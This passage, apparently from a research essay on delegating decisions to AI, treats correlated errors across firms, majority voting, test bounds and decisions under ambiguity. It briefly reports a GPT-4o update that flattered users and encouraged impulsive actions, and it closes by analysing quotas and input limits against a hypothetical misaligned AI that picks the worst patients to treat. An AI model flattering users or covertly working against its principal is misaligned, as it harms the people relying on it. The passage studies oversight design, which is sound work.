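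The cause of shared errors matters to a principal deciding what to do about them, although an insurer has to pay for the losses whatever the cause. Keeping people in charge will prevent many joint errors if the models share a weakness that people don't have, but not if the cases are hard for everyone, because people will often get those wrong too.

### Comparison with people

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 questions from the prediction site Metaculus. The average correlation of their errors was 0.77. Spiro compares this with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which he takes from earlier research on other people. There is little evidence on how strongly people's errors correlate on the same decisions.

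The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how much the models' judgements had in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who always said 50% would make the same error on each question, either +0.5 or −0.5, so their errors would correlate perfectly. The errors of any two cautious forecasters will tend to correlate for the same reason. A fair comparison with humans would need their forecasts on the same questions, scored individually.

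Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the Metaculus crowd moved towards the models' forecasts. But it also moved towards the truth, and after allowing for that, the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters, who were much more accurate than the models, are also the people least likely to copy them.

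*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million real job applications to 156 employers, all screened by one supplier, pymetrics. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation every time, more than chance would produce. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

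Most of these positions used different algorithms, but the algorithms drew on the same online games. Pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone many times. Firms can therefore share errors by relying on the same data, even if each has its own model.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented job applications to 108 large US firms, which used a mixture of screening methods. The pattern of rejections was close to what independent decisions would produce. However, the experimenters had made the résumés about equally appealing, so the firms had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, and competent recruiters would often reject the same people even when deciding independently. This comparison therefore probably exaggerates the effect of using one supplier.

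### One model used many times

When many firms use one model, whether they share its errors depends partly on whether they ask it the same questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this by asking models for rough numerical estimates. On its main set of questions, errors correlated at 0.91 when the same model answered twice, and at 0.59 between different models. A model's answers varied between attempts, but around an average that was wrong. Removing suspected mistakes in the answer key changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

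Two firms that ask the same model the same tax question would thus have most of their error in common, and somewhat less if they used different models. Firms that ask different questions may share hardly any errors, unless the model has a fault that affects a whole range of cases. Such a fault could affect many firms, because three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026).

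An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 had a fault of this kind. The new version flattered ChatGPT users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April, and began restoring the old version the next day, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

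OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and the company believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

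The trial was a poor check because it relied partly on the same kind of user ratings that had helped to cause the problem. A firm that judged its AI by customer satisfaction could have made the same mistake. The case shows how quickly a shared fault can spread, but it provides no error rate or correlation because OpenAI did not publish how many answers were affected or what they led people to do.

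Waymo's driverless taxis show that cars can share a fault and still have a low average rate of harm. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports company figures that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. If only injuries counted, the expected-cost rule would clearly favour the cars.

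On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered the same closed construction zone on a California freeway. In a separate incident, another Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. According to the company, nobody was hurt and no cars collided.

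Waymo had already paused freeway rides after similar incidents in May. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars because they risked driving into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). It began bringing freeway rides back in late July, but the problem recurred. In November it issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over a failure to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

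The fault affected only cars that came across particular road closures, not every car at once as in version B. But once regulators and Waymo saw it as a fault in the system, they took every driverless car off the freeways, including cars that had never made the mistake. When one person drives into a closed lane, other drivers can carry on. The response to a shared fault can therefore burden all users at once, even if the errors are scattered.

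The injury figures can't show whether the freeway ban was excessive. They end in June and cover all of Waymo's driverless driving, while passengers in California had only been able to take freeway trips since November 2025. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, adds that the software keeps changing, so many of those miles may have been driven by a version no longer in use.

### From test errors to losses

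A wrong answer on a test does no harm, and tests usually count every error equally. In a bank, most errors may be small and a few ruinous. In that case, the average correlation between models' errors is a poor guide to whether their ruinous errors coincide.

Suppose two models make ordinary errors independently, each in 8% of decisions, and both fail severely on the same 1 in 10,000 decisions. The correlation between their errors is only about 0.001, and a test of 400 questions has a 4% chance of including a severe failure. Yet if a severe failure causes 10,000 times as much loss as an ordinary error, severe failures account for more than 90% of each model's expected loss. Conversely, two models might share most of their ordinary errors but fail severely on different decisions.

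Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable.

A test correlation of 0.56 also can't be used in place of the 0.5 in version B, because the test compares different models answering the same question, while version B has firms using one model for different decisions in the same round. To measure the figure for version B, researchers would need records of errors from many firms over a long period, because a single round would almost certainly show no sign of the shared fault.

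## Whether other people's errors should matter to the one who delegates

Even if researchers measured how strongly firms' errors correlate, a single firm might have no use for the figure. The argument for ignoring it has three premises:

1. A firm's loss depends only on whether its own decision is wrong.
2. The chance that its decision is wrong is the same whoever else uses the model.
3. What is rational for the firm depends only on its own losses and their chances.

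If all three are true, the correlation between users' errors is irrelevant to each user. That is why the expected-cost rule gave the same answer in version A of the 1,000-firm example, where errors are independent, and in version B, where half of each firm's risk comes from a shared fault.

### When failing together changes the cost

The first premise is false if a company needs help after an error when other companies need the same help. A company whose AI has corrupted its accounts can normally find an accountant to repair them. If 1,000 companies need one in the same week, most will wait or pay more, and there may be too few lawyers and lenders as well. *Cash-in-the-market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) describes this problem among banks. As more banks fail, more assets are for sale and the surviving banks have less total cash to buy them,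 so prices fall.

The expected-cost rule can account for this by letting the loss per error vary. Suppose an error in version B costs $100,000 in an ordinary round but $300,000 in a round with a shared fault. Delegating then costs a firm an average of $2,000 per round instead of $1,000, which is still less than the roughly $3,000 that people's errors cost. The firm should keep people only if an error during a shared fault costs more than about $512,000, or five times the usual amount. Only a severe shortage would change the decision in this example, but a milder one could if the AI's advantage were smaller.

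Many errors can be dealt with without scarce help, so they do no more harm when others make them too. A bank that makes a bad small loan, for example, loses the same amount whether or not other banks did the same. Other firms' failures may also harm a firm, for instance by losing it customers, but this happens whether or not it delegates, so it can usually leave that harm out of the comparison.

People can also lose less when they fail together than when they fail alone. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, explain why with a model of banks that rely on short-term debt. In a crisis, a central bank can help them by cutting interest rates, but this affects the whole economy, and part of the harm is the same however many banks are in trouble. The central bank won't cut rates to save a few banks, but has little choice if nearly all of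 them are in trouble. A bank therefore does badly if it takes a risk that few others take, and gives up profit if it avoids a risk that nearly all of them take. When banks in the model can choose how closely their misfortunes coincide, they choose the highest correlation available.

The same incentive could lead firms to choose a worse AI. Suppose in version B somebody covers 80% of the losses from a shared fault, but nothing when a firm errs alone. The popular AI then costs a firm $600 per round on average, and whoever funds the rescue pays another $400. A less popular AI with independent errors and an error rate of 0.8% costs the firm $800, so the firm chooses the popular one even though it makes more errors.

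Some firms gain by being different from their rivals. In a related model by Acharya and Yorulmazer, which Farhi and Tirole discuss, a surviving bank can buy a failed rival, so each bank has a reason not to fail at the same time as the other. The banks still prefer to fail together if the rescue is worth more than the purchase. Rescue is probably less likely for AI errors than for a banking crisis, since a government that wouldn't let its banks collapse might well let 1,000 firms lose $100,000 each.

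Managers can have a reason to follow the crowd even if their firm has none. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that managers who care about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. As Moreno de Barreda (2011) summarises the mechanism in *Reputational Herding*, able managers all see part of the same truth while poor managers see unrelated noise, so a manager who makes the same mistake as everyone else looks more able than one who fails alone. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, show that herding doesn't generally require able managers' information to be correlated in this way.

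Shared blame protects the manager's career, but the firm still loses its $100,000. The first premise can be true for the firm while the person who chooses the AI acts as if it were false. A board should therefore be wary if the main argument for a model is that competitors use it.

### When popularity changes the error rate

The second premise is most plausible for mistakes that come from a model's training. A model that misreads a tax rule will misread it whether it has ten users or ten million. The premise is less plausible for attacks. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), on AI in US banks, warns that an attack or flaw affecting one bank's system is likely to affect every bank with a similar system. An attacker can therefore spread the cost of finding a weakness over many victims. If an attack costs $5 million to develop and earns $10,000 per firm, it is profitable against 1,000 firms but not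 against 100.

It is unclear how strongly attackers respond to this incentive. A popular AI also has more users to report faults, and its supplier can afford more testing. Attacks would reverse the decision in version B only if they raised the frequency of shared faults from one round in 200 to about one in 40.

A technology's popularity can also weaken checking inside a firm. Tenev (2025), in *Coordinated Shirking in Technology Adoption*, models workers who should test a new technology before using it. Their manager can't see whether they did. She can only replace those whose work fails, and replacements become more expensive as she needs more of them. Workers therefore test the technology if few of them use it, but not if most do, because she can't afford to replace them all. In that case, even a worker who discovers a flaw will keep using the technology, because it brings higher pay and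 no risk of punishment.

Suppose the technology raises output by 20% but has a 10% chance of being so flawed that it produces nothing, and a test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. By Tenev's formulas, average output per user is 1.152 with testing and 1.08 without, compared with 1 for the old method. Tenev suggests paying workers by results, or announcing that the most senior user will be dismissed first. Under the second policy, the most senior worker in any group has a reason to test, which removes the safety in numbers.

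A single firm can reply that its own choice hardly affects a model's popularity, so it can take the error rate as given, including errors caused by attacks, and decide on that basis. This defends the premise well if the firm's estimate reflects the model's present popularity. An error rate measured when the model had few users may be too low.

### When other people's losses count

The third premise leaves room for concern about others, since a firm that cares about its customers can count their losses as its own and still choose by expected cost. But the firm may also have duties to people who had no say in the choice. Douglas et al. (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, argue that people can be at ethical risk from an AI because they depend on somebody else's decisions about it. Loan applicants, for example, depend in this way on a bank that delegates its approvals to an AI.

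Duties of this kind don't automatically make correlation relevant, because each applicant faces the same 1% chance of a wrong decision in versions A and B. Correlation matters to applicants if every other lender would reject them too, or if the errors overload whoever has to deal with them, so that the harm grows faster than the number of errors. It can also matter when no individual suffers a noticeable loss. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that if many people take advice from a few models, those models' built-in values could push a whole population in the same direction. It also notes that AI advice can give people access to expertise they couldn't otherwise afford.

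Another objection is that a firm shouldn't do what would be harmful if everyone did it. But a firm that refuses to delegate in version B does little for anyone, because the 999 others are still exposed to the same fault and the firm pays an extra $2,000 per round for its own people's errors. In *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf?* (LSE, 2021), the philosopher Johanna Thoma makes a related point about self-driving cars. One owner has to take other cars' behaviour as fixed, while someone considering all the cars together can ask which driving styles would be safest for everyone. A firm might therefore reasonably support a rule limiting reliance on one model without following such a rule alone.

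Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* also shows that attitudes to risk can depend on who is choosing. A rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Someone facing this choice once may reasonably prefer the certain rescue. A designer who must decide 100 such cases at once can save 100 people for certain. Taking the risk each time would save 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that, from the designer's perspective, the AI should choose whatever saves the most people on average.

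That conclusion depends on the cases being independent, as Thoma assumes. If one shared fault determines the outcome of all 100 rescues, the risky choice saves either 300 people or nobody, with equal probability. The designer then faces the single rescuer's choice with 100 times as many lives at stake, and caution is at least as reasonable as it is for the rescuer. Correlation therefore gives a designer or regulator a reason for caution that a single user doesn't have.

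Part of Thoma's argument applies again when the case is repeated over time. In 1,000 rounds of version B, people would make about 30,000 errors and the AI about 10,000. The AI would do worse only if it had at least 26 shared faults, and the expected number is five. But the firms would benefit from the AI's lower average only if they survived each bad round.

The irrelevance argument is therefore sound for a firm if its errors cost the same whether or not other firms make them too, its estimate of the error rate already reflects the model's popularity, and it has no duty to consider how errors combine across firms. Many small commercial decisions meet these conditions.

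### One user's repeated decisions

A firm that can ignore everyone else's errors still has to consider how its own errors combine. Herrmann and colleagues' framework calculates a decision-maker's expected loss by adding up the loss from each possible problem, weighted by its probability. Correlation between errors does not affect this sum, and the paper leaves sequences of decisions to future work. Ignoring correlation is fine if losses are additive, meaning that two errors do exactly twice as much harm as one, but a bank may be able to absorb one bad loan and not two.

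Suppose a firm has two decisions to make, and a single error costs $100,000. People err independently in 3% of cases. The AI errs in 1%, but it gets either both decisions right or both wrong. The expected costs are:

| | Two errors cost $200,000 | Two errors cost $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| People make both decisions | $6,000 | $6,720 |
| The AI makes one and a person the other | $4,000 | $4,240 |
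| The AI makes both decisions | $2,000 | $10,000 |

If losses are additive, the firm should delegate both decisions. If two errors together cost $1 million, delegating only one decision is better than leaving both to people, but delegating both is the worst option. The AI is equally reliable on each decision, so testing it on one at a time wouldn't reveal that its errors are correlated. Even if the correlation were only 0.5, delegating both would have an expected cost of $6,040, still more than dividing the work.

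Total trust is the condition under which a principal would delegate every decision to an AI. It covers correlated errors because it applies to every quantity, including the combined loss. A principal could trust an AI about the profit on each loan but not about whether the bank will stay solvent, so before delegating a whole class of decisions, she needs to consider the distribution of total losses as well as the error rate for a typical case.

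### Several advisers

One way to reduce errors is to ask several AIs and follow the majority. The mathematical case for this goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each of *M* voters independently has the same probability *p* of giving the right answer to a yes-or-no question, and *p* is above one half, a majority becomes more reliable as voters are added in pairs, and the chance that it is right approaches certainty. For three voters:

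> chance that the majority is right = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

Three independent advisers who are each wrong 10% of the time are all wrong in 0.1% of cases, and exactly two are wrong in 2.7%, so the majority is wrong in 2.8%. Now suppose that half the time all three are right or wrong together, still with a 10% chance of error, and otherwise they err independently. The majority is then wrong in 6.4% of cases, the average of 10% and 2.8%. The shared errors remove half the benefit of asking three advisers instead of one.

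The error rate and correlation don't fully determine how well a majority does, as *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) points out, because they leave open how often all three advisers are wrong. In each of these cases, a single adviser is wrong 10% of the time:

| Pattern of errors | Correlation | All three wrong | Exactly two wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.1% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
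| One shared draw half the time | 0.5 | 5.05% | 1.35% | 6.4% |
| Error rate varies smoothly between questions | 0.5 | 3.85% | 4.95% | 8.8% |
| Errors always come in pairs | 0.44 | 0% | 15% | 15% |

The third pattern uses the beta distribution, as *Unanimously Bullish* does in its proof that majority accuracy falls as correlation rises. In the last pattern, following the majority is worse than asking one adviser. Such an extreme arrangement is unlikely, and it can't occur if correlation stays moderate. The philosopher Rasmus Jaksland shows that a majority vote is then more likely to be right than the average voter, even in the worst case. For these three advisers, a correlation below about 0.26 guarantees this.

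Adding more advisers doesn't solve the problem. If they share one draw half the time, the majority is wrong in at least 5% of cases, however many there are. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar limit for models that share an underlying factor. With 90% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' underlying scores, its formula gives a minimum error rate of about 3.5%. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) explains why such a limit exists. As advisers are added, the share who are right on a question settles near their average accuracy if their errors are independent, but keeps varying from question to question if their errors are correlated.

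Extra votes from real models are often nearly useless. In *Unanimously Bullish*, the errors of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek in stock-market calls had a correlation of 0.96, which by a standard formula makes their three votes equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as a single model of average accuracy. It would have been right 64.9% of the time if the errors had been independent.

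In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine older models from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right on 72.0% of questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% predicted for independent voters. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though a firm may not know in advance which model is best. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help, and it raised the correlation to 0.46.

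Kohli also estimates that panels of people provide about twice as many independent votes as the models. This comparison probably makes people look more independent than they are, because the estimate draws each person's answer separately from the pool of answers to a question and so leaves out habits that particular people share. The study also counted whatever most annotators said as the right answer, which gives people another advantage.

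*SLMJury* (2026) tests small language models as judges. The best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. When the models debated, they did no better than their strongest member.

Giving a model different information can be more useful than changing the model. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model in three ways to classify speakers at city council meetings, changing the examples and context it received. The three methods were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, so correlation removed most of the possible gain. Still, between 24% and 30% of each method's errors were unique to it, even though all three used the same model.

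### What agreement is worth as evidence

Suppose a bank asks a second AI about a loan, and the second AI agrees with the first. Philosophers disagree about how much such agreement should count. Alvin Goldman imagined followers who repeat whatever their guru says. If they would agree with the guru whether he was right or wrong, having more of them adds no evidence. Jennifer Lackey replied that experts who rely on a common source may still judge that source for themselves, so their agreement can add some evidence.

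Barnett (2019) proposes in *Belief dependence* that an important factor in how much experts' agreement is worth is whether somebody should have expected it. If their agreement was certain in advance, twenty experts provide no more evidence than one. This seems right when agreement is completely certain. When it is less than certain, its predictability alone doesn't determine how strong the evidence is, because two very good independent advisers also agree predictably, and the second one's agreement is still strong evidence.

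For a more exact test, the bank should use probability theory to compare how likely the second AI is to agree when the first is right with how likely it is to agree when the first is wrong. If both AIs have a 10% error rate and their errors are independent, these chances are 90% and 10%. Agreement is then nine times as likely when the first AI is right, and the chance that the first answer is wrong falls from 10% to 1.2% if the second AI agrees. With a correlation of 0.5, the chances of agreement are 95% and 55%, and the chance of error falls only to 6%. For Goldman's followers, the two chances of agreement are equal, so agreement doesn't change the chance of error. Lackey's experts fall in between, depending on how well they can detect their source's mistakes.

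Unanimity can therefore be much less reassuring than it looks. When three advisers with independent errors and a 10% error rate all agree, they are wrong about once in 730 times. If half the time they all give one shared answer, with the same error rate, they are wrong about once in 17 times when they agree. Kohli's nine models were wrong on 9.1% of the questions on which they were unanimous. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, cite experiments in which both individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent.

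A bank can look for correlated errors by counting how often two AIs disagree, even before it learns which answers were right. Two independent AIs with 10% error rates should disagree on 18% of yes-or-no decisions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they should disagree on only 9%. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall a "dissent deficit", but warn that easy questions and differences in accuracy can also reduce disagreement. The bank therefore needs a reasonable estimate of each AI's error rate on cases like its own.

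The bank can then work out what a second opinion is worth. Suppose both AIs have a 1% error rate, an error costs $100,000, and a person correctly settles every disagreement. A second AI with independent errors prevents an average loss of $990 per decision. At a correlation of 0.5 it prevents $495, and at the 0.96 found in *Unanimously Bullish* it prevents about $40. These amounts are the most the bank should pay per decision for the second AI and the person's time combined.

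## Error rates that are unknown or that change

A bank needs the AI's error rate to decide whether to delegate loan decisions or to work out what a second opinion is worth, but it can only estimate that rate from test results and perhaps some months of experience. This evidence can mislead the bank if the errors are correlated, and it goes out of date when the AI or the loans change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that systematic tests of AI agents' reliability are limited and unstandardised, that some faults may appear only in real use, and that there is little empirical evidence on correlated failures among agents.

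### What an error-free test can establish

Suppose the bank tries an AI on 300 old loan applications and finds no errors. An AI with a 1% error rate would do this only 4.9% of the time if its errors were independent, so the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper bound is 3 divided by the number of error-free trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to safety tests of AI models. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free trials, and a bound of 0.01% takes about 30,000.

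Kaur also derives how the amount of testing needed depends on the stakes. Suppose the bank thinks the AI's error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, and that using the worse AI would cost 100 times as much as needlessly delaying the better one. The bank should keep testing until an error-free record makes the 1% rate 100 times less likely than the 0.5% rate, which takes 915 trials.

These figures assume independent trials. Loan applications from one region or one week may share whatever makes the AI go wrong, and Kaur points out that test-writers often produce many AI safety prompts from a few templates. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would be about as informative:

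> effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of trials, *m* is the number in each related group and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. If the correlation is 1, each group counts as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains. If all 300 applications form one group with a correlation of only 0.05, they count as about 19 independent ones, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 1% to nearly 15%.

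Kaur calls this last step a rough heuristic, because the formula corrects the variance but not the chance of seeing no errors. If the error rate varies between groups according to a beta distribution, the bound is about 5.5%. Other patterns with the same correlation give bounds from about 1% to almost 50%. The highest bound comes from an AI that makes no errors on one day in 20 and gets about half its decisions wrong on the other days, if the bank happened to test it on an error-free day. Correlation therefore makes an error-free test weaker evidence, but the bank can't tell how much weaker from the correlation alone. It can reduce the problem by taking ten applications from each of 30 weeks. With the same correlation within each week, these would be equivalent to about 207 independent trials.

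Published results don't always allow this correction. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an old Anthropic model, which reported harmful results on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, so the card doesn't give the rate that matters to a user, which is how often a single response was harmful.

A fault that affects everyone at once is even harder to rule out. In version B of the 1,000-firm example, each round gives 1,000 chances to see an ordinary error but only one chance to see the shared fault. To conclude with 95% confidence that the fault occurs in less than 0.5% of rounds, the firms need to observe about 600 rounds without it, no matter how many firms take part. At one round a week, that would take about eleven and a half years.

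### When a clean record becomes suspicious

A very long series of tests with no observed failures can even reduce confidence in a system if the tests might be unable to detect its failures. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, calculate the lowest confidence that an assessor can justify when she is not certain that test results are independent.

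In a simplified version of one of their examples, she wants a system that fails less than once in 10,000 uses. She thinks there is a 75% chance that the system is good and fails once in 100,000 uses, and a 20% chance that it is bad and fails once in 10,000. Failures are independent in both cases. She gives the remaining 5% to the possibility that the system is just as bad but nearly always passes every test, perhaps because the test cases are too easy or the marking misses failures.

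| Tests without a failure | Her confidence that the system is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 30,000 | 90% |
| 300,000 | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | less than 0.1% |

If the first tests produce no failures, they rule out an ordinary bad system. But even a good system should fail about ten times in a million tests, so having no failures by then suggests that the test is faulty. In Salako and Zhao's calculations for self-driving cars, a few isolated failures can make an assessor more confident than no failures would, because they are evidence that failures don't come in clusters.

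A long clean record doesn't count against a nuclear shutdown system simple enough to have no faults, because perfection could also explain the record. A foundation model is more like a self-driving car, since nobody expects either to be perfect. However, the assessor in these calculations is deliberately pessimistic, and good evidence that the tests are hard and correctly marked would remove most of her doubt.

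Counting past errors also leaves out kinds of error that haven't happened yet. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate their probability by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of trials. If 1,000 trial sessions produced 12 types of failure once each, the chance that the next session produces a new type is about 1.2%.

A developer who checks this figure after every test and stops when it looks good has many chances to stop when it looks good only by luck. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) construct an upper bound that stays valid whenever she stops. Under their rule, she should deploy once the bound falls below the chance of a new failure type that she is willing to accept. She has to recognise each failure and judge whether its type is new. In the basic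 version, her tests also have to be independent draws from real use, and tests from a single week don't meet that condition if some faults appear only in certain weeks.

### Why an unknown error rate makes errors correlated

Even if an AI's errors are independent, not knowing their rate makes them correlated from the principal's point of view. Suppose that in the 1,000-firm example, the firms' beliefs about the AI's error rate follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99. The mean is 1%, as in version A, but there is a 5% chance that the rate is above 3%, which would make the AI worse than people. If the first firm's decision is wrong, the rate is more likely to be high, so the chance that the second firm's decision is wrong rises from 1% to 2%. The correlation is about 0.01, which in the earlier calculation raised the standard deviation of errors per round from 3.1 to 10.4.

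*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) uses a similar model for test questions that belong to the same task and so share an unknown success rate. Of the methods it compares for calculating a margin of error, only one that includes the shared rate is accurate at every sample size.

This kind of correlation shrinks as the firms learn the AI's error rate. After 10,000 decisions with 100 errors, the standard deviation would fall to 3.3. Correlation caused by a shared fault would remain, because it comes from the AI and not from the firms' ignorance. Using several AIs also helps at the start. If ten AIs each served 100 firms and their error rates were unrelated, the standard deviation would be 4.4 instead of 10.4. Real models share many weaknesses, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

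Firms that use the same model can share what they learn about it. A firm that makes one decision per round needs 300 rounds to collect 300 trials, while 1,000 such firms that tell each other about their errors collect 1,000 trials in one round. A single repair to the model can also protect all of them.

How much this is worth depends on whether a fault affects the firms a few at a time or all at once. Suppose each firm has a 0.5% chance per round of meeting a type of case that its AI always gets wrong, and the supplier repairs the fault after the first round in which anyone reports it. If the firms use 1,000 separate AIs, each with its own fault, every firm eventually makes the error once, at a total cost of $100 million. If they share one AI, about five firms make the error before the repair, at a cost of about $500,000. But if the shared AI's fault affects every firm in the same round,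 as in version B, it costs $100 million before the supplier can repair it.

Firms also have to report errors they might prefer to hide, and the repair has to work. The repair in Waymo's June recall over construction zones did not work.

### Choosing without known probabilities

A beta distribution is a convenient way to describe ignorance, but a firm may have no good reason to prefer one curve to another. Economists call this ambiguity, meaning uncertainty in which the probabilities themselves are not known. Suppose a firm knows only that the AI's error rate is somewhere between 0.2% and 5%. At $100,000 per error, delegating costs between $200 and $5,000 per decision on average, compared with $3,000 for people. Whether it should delegate depends on the rule it uses:

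| Rule | Cost that the firm assigns to delegating | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average, with all rates in the range equally likely | $2,600 | Delegate |
| Worst case | $5,000 | Keep people |
| 40% weight on the worst case, 60% on the best | $2,120 | Delegate |
| 70% weight on the worst case, 30% on the best | $3,560 | Keep people |

Averaging over a prior, meaning a set of probabilities chosen before seeing the evidence, is the natural extension of the expected-cost rule, and it gives the firm a way to update its view as results come in. But when there is little evidence, the prior can determine the answer. A firm that thought high error rates were twice as likely as low ones could refuse the same AI.

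The worst-case rule requires only the range of possible error rates, but the decision then depends heavily on the upper limit. The 300 trials without an error put that limit at 1% if they were independent, and at 5.5% or 15% if they were not, so the firm could delegate or refuse on the same record. The firm also has to judge people by their worst case, because comparing the AI's worst case with people's average performance would favour people even if the firm knew equally little about both.

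The weighted rule, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, lets the bank choose how pessimistic to be. In this example, the bank delegates if it gives the worst case less than 58% of the weight. The evidence doesn't determine the weight, and the rule uses only the two extremes, so an error rate near 5% counts the same whether it is very unlikely or the most likely outcome. For small loans, where the bank can stop after a few bad months, averaging seems the most sensible of the three rules. Insurers, who have few records of AI losses, also have to decide how much weight to give the worst case.

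### An AI that may have the wrong aims

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) apply the weighted rule to a principal who doesn't know whether an AI shares her aims. She must decide which patients to treat. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it harms, and not treating is worth 0. She knows what share of each group would benefit, but not which patients. The AI may be able to tell which ones would. An aligned AI makes the best choices for her, and a misaligned one makes the worst.

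She can't check the AI's reasoning case by case, but she can set a quota that fixes the share of each group it must treat. She can also limit how much the AI's inputs reveal about whether treatment would help a patient.

In a group of 100 patients, 90 would benefit from treatment and 10 would be harmed. If the principal doesn't rely on the AI, she treats everyone and gets 90 − 10 = 80, or 0.8 per patient. If she relies on it without limiting its inputs, she sets the quota at 90%. An aligned AI then treats exactly the 90 patients who would benefit, which yields 0.9 per patient. A misaligned AI treats all 10 who would be harmed and only 80 of the others, which yields 0.7. Without a quota, it could do much worse by treating only those 10.

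The principal can gain 0.1 or lose 0.1, so she should rely on the AI only if she gives the worst case less than half the weight. Fudenberg and Liang prove that this holds for every group when inputs are unrestricted. A quota limits the possible gain and loss but can't make the gain larger than the loss.

Limiting the inputs can, if the principal does it in the right direction. Most of this group benefits from treatment, so the AI is useful for finding the few who don't. She should let it see information that identifies those patients with certainty. But she should withhold information that identifies with certainty who would benefit, because a misaligned AI could use it to turn those patients away. Suppose no input can put a patient's chance of benefiting above 93.75%, and she sets the quota at 96%:

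| | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Rely on the AI, unrestricted inputs, 90% quota | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Rely on the AI, limited inputs, 96% quota | 0.84 | 0.765 |

Now she can gain 0.04 or lose 0.035. If she adjusts the limits to suit her caution, she can justify relying on the AI in this group until the weight she puts on the worst case reaches about 56%, rather than 50%.

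When patients fall into several groups, the principal should delegate first for the groups in which about half the patients would benefit from treatment. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, treatment helps 44% of the youngest patients, 70% of the middle group and 10% of the oldest. Under their formula, a principal who becomes more cautious should stop relying on the AI for the oldest patients when the weight on the worst case reaches 56%, for the middle group at 71% and for the youngest at 90%.

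It makes sense to delegate the most uncertain cases first, because where nearly everyone or almost no one benefits, treating everyone or no one already works well and the AI can add little. In a group where about half of patients benefit, limiting the AI's inputs can stop a misaligned AI from selecting patients who are much less likely than average to benefit, and treating average patients roughly breaks even.

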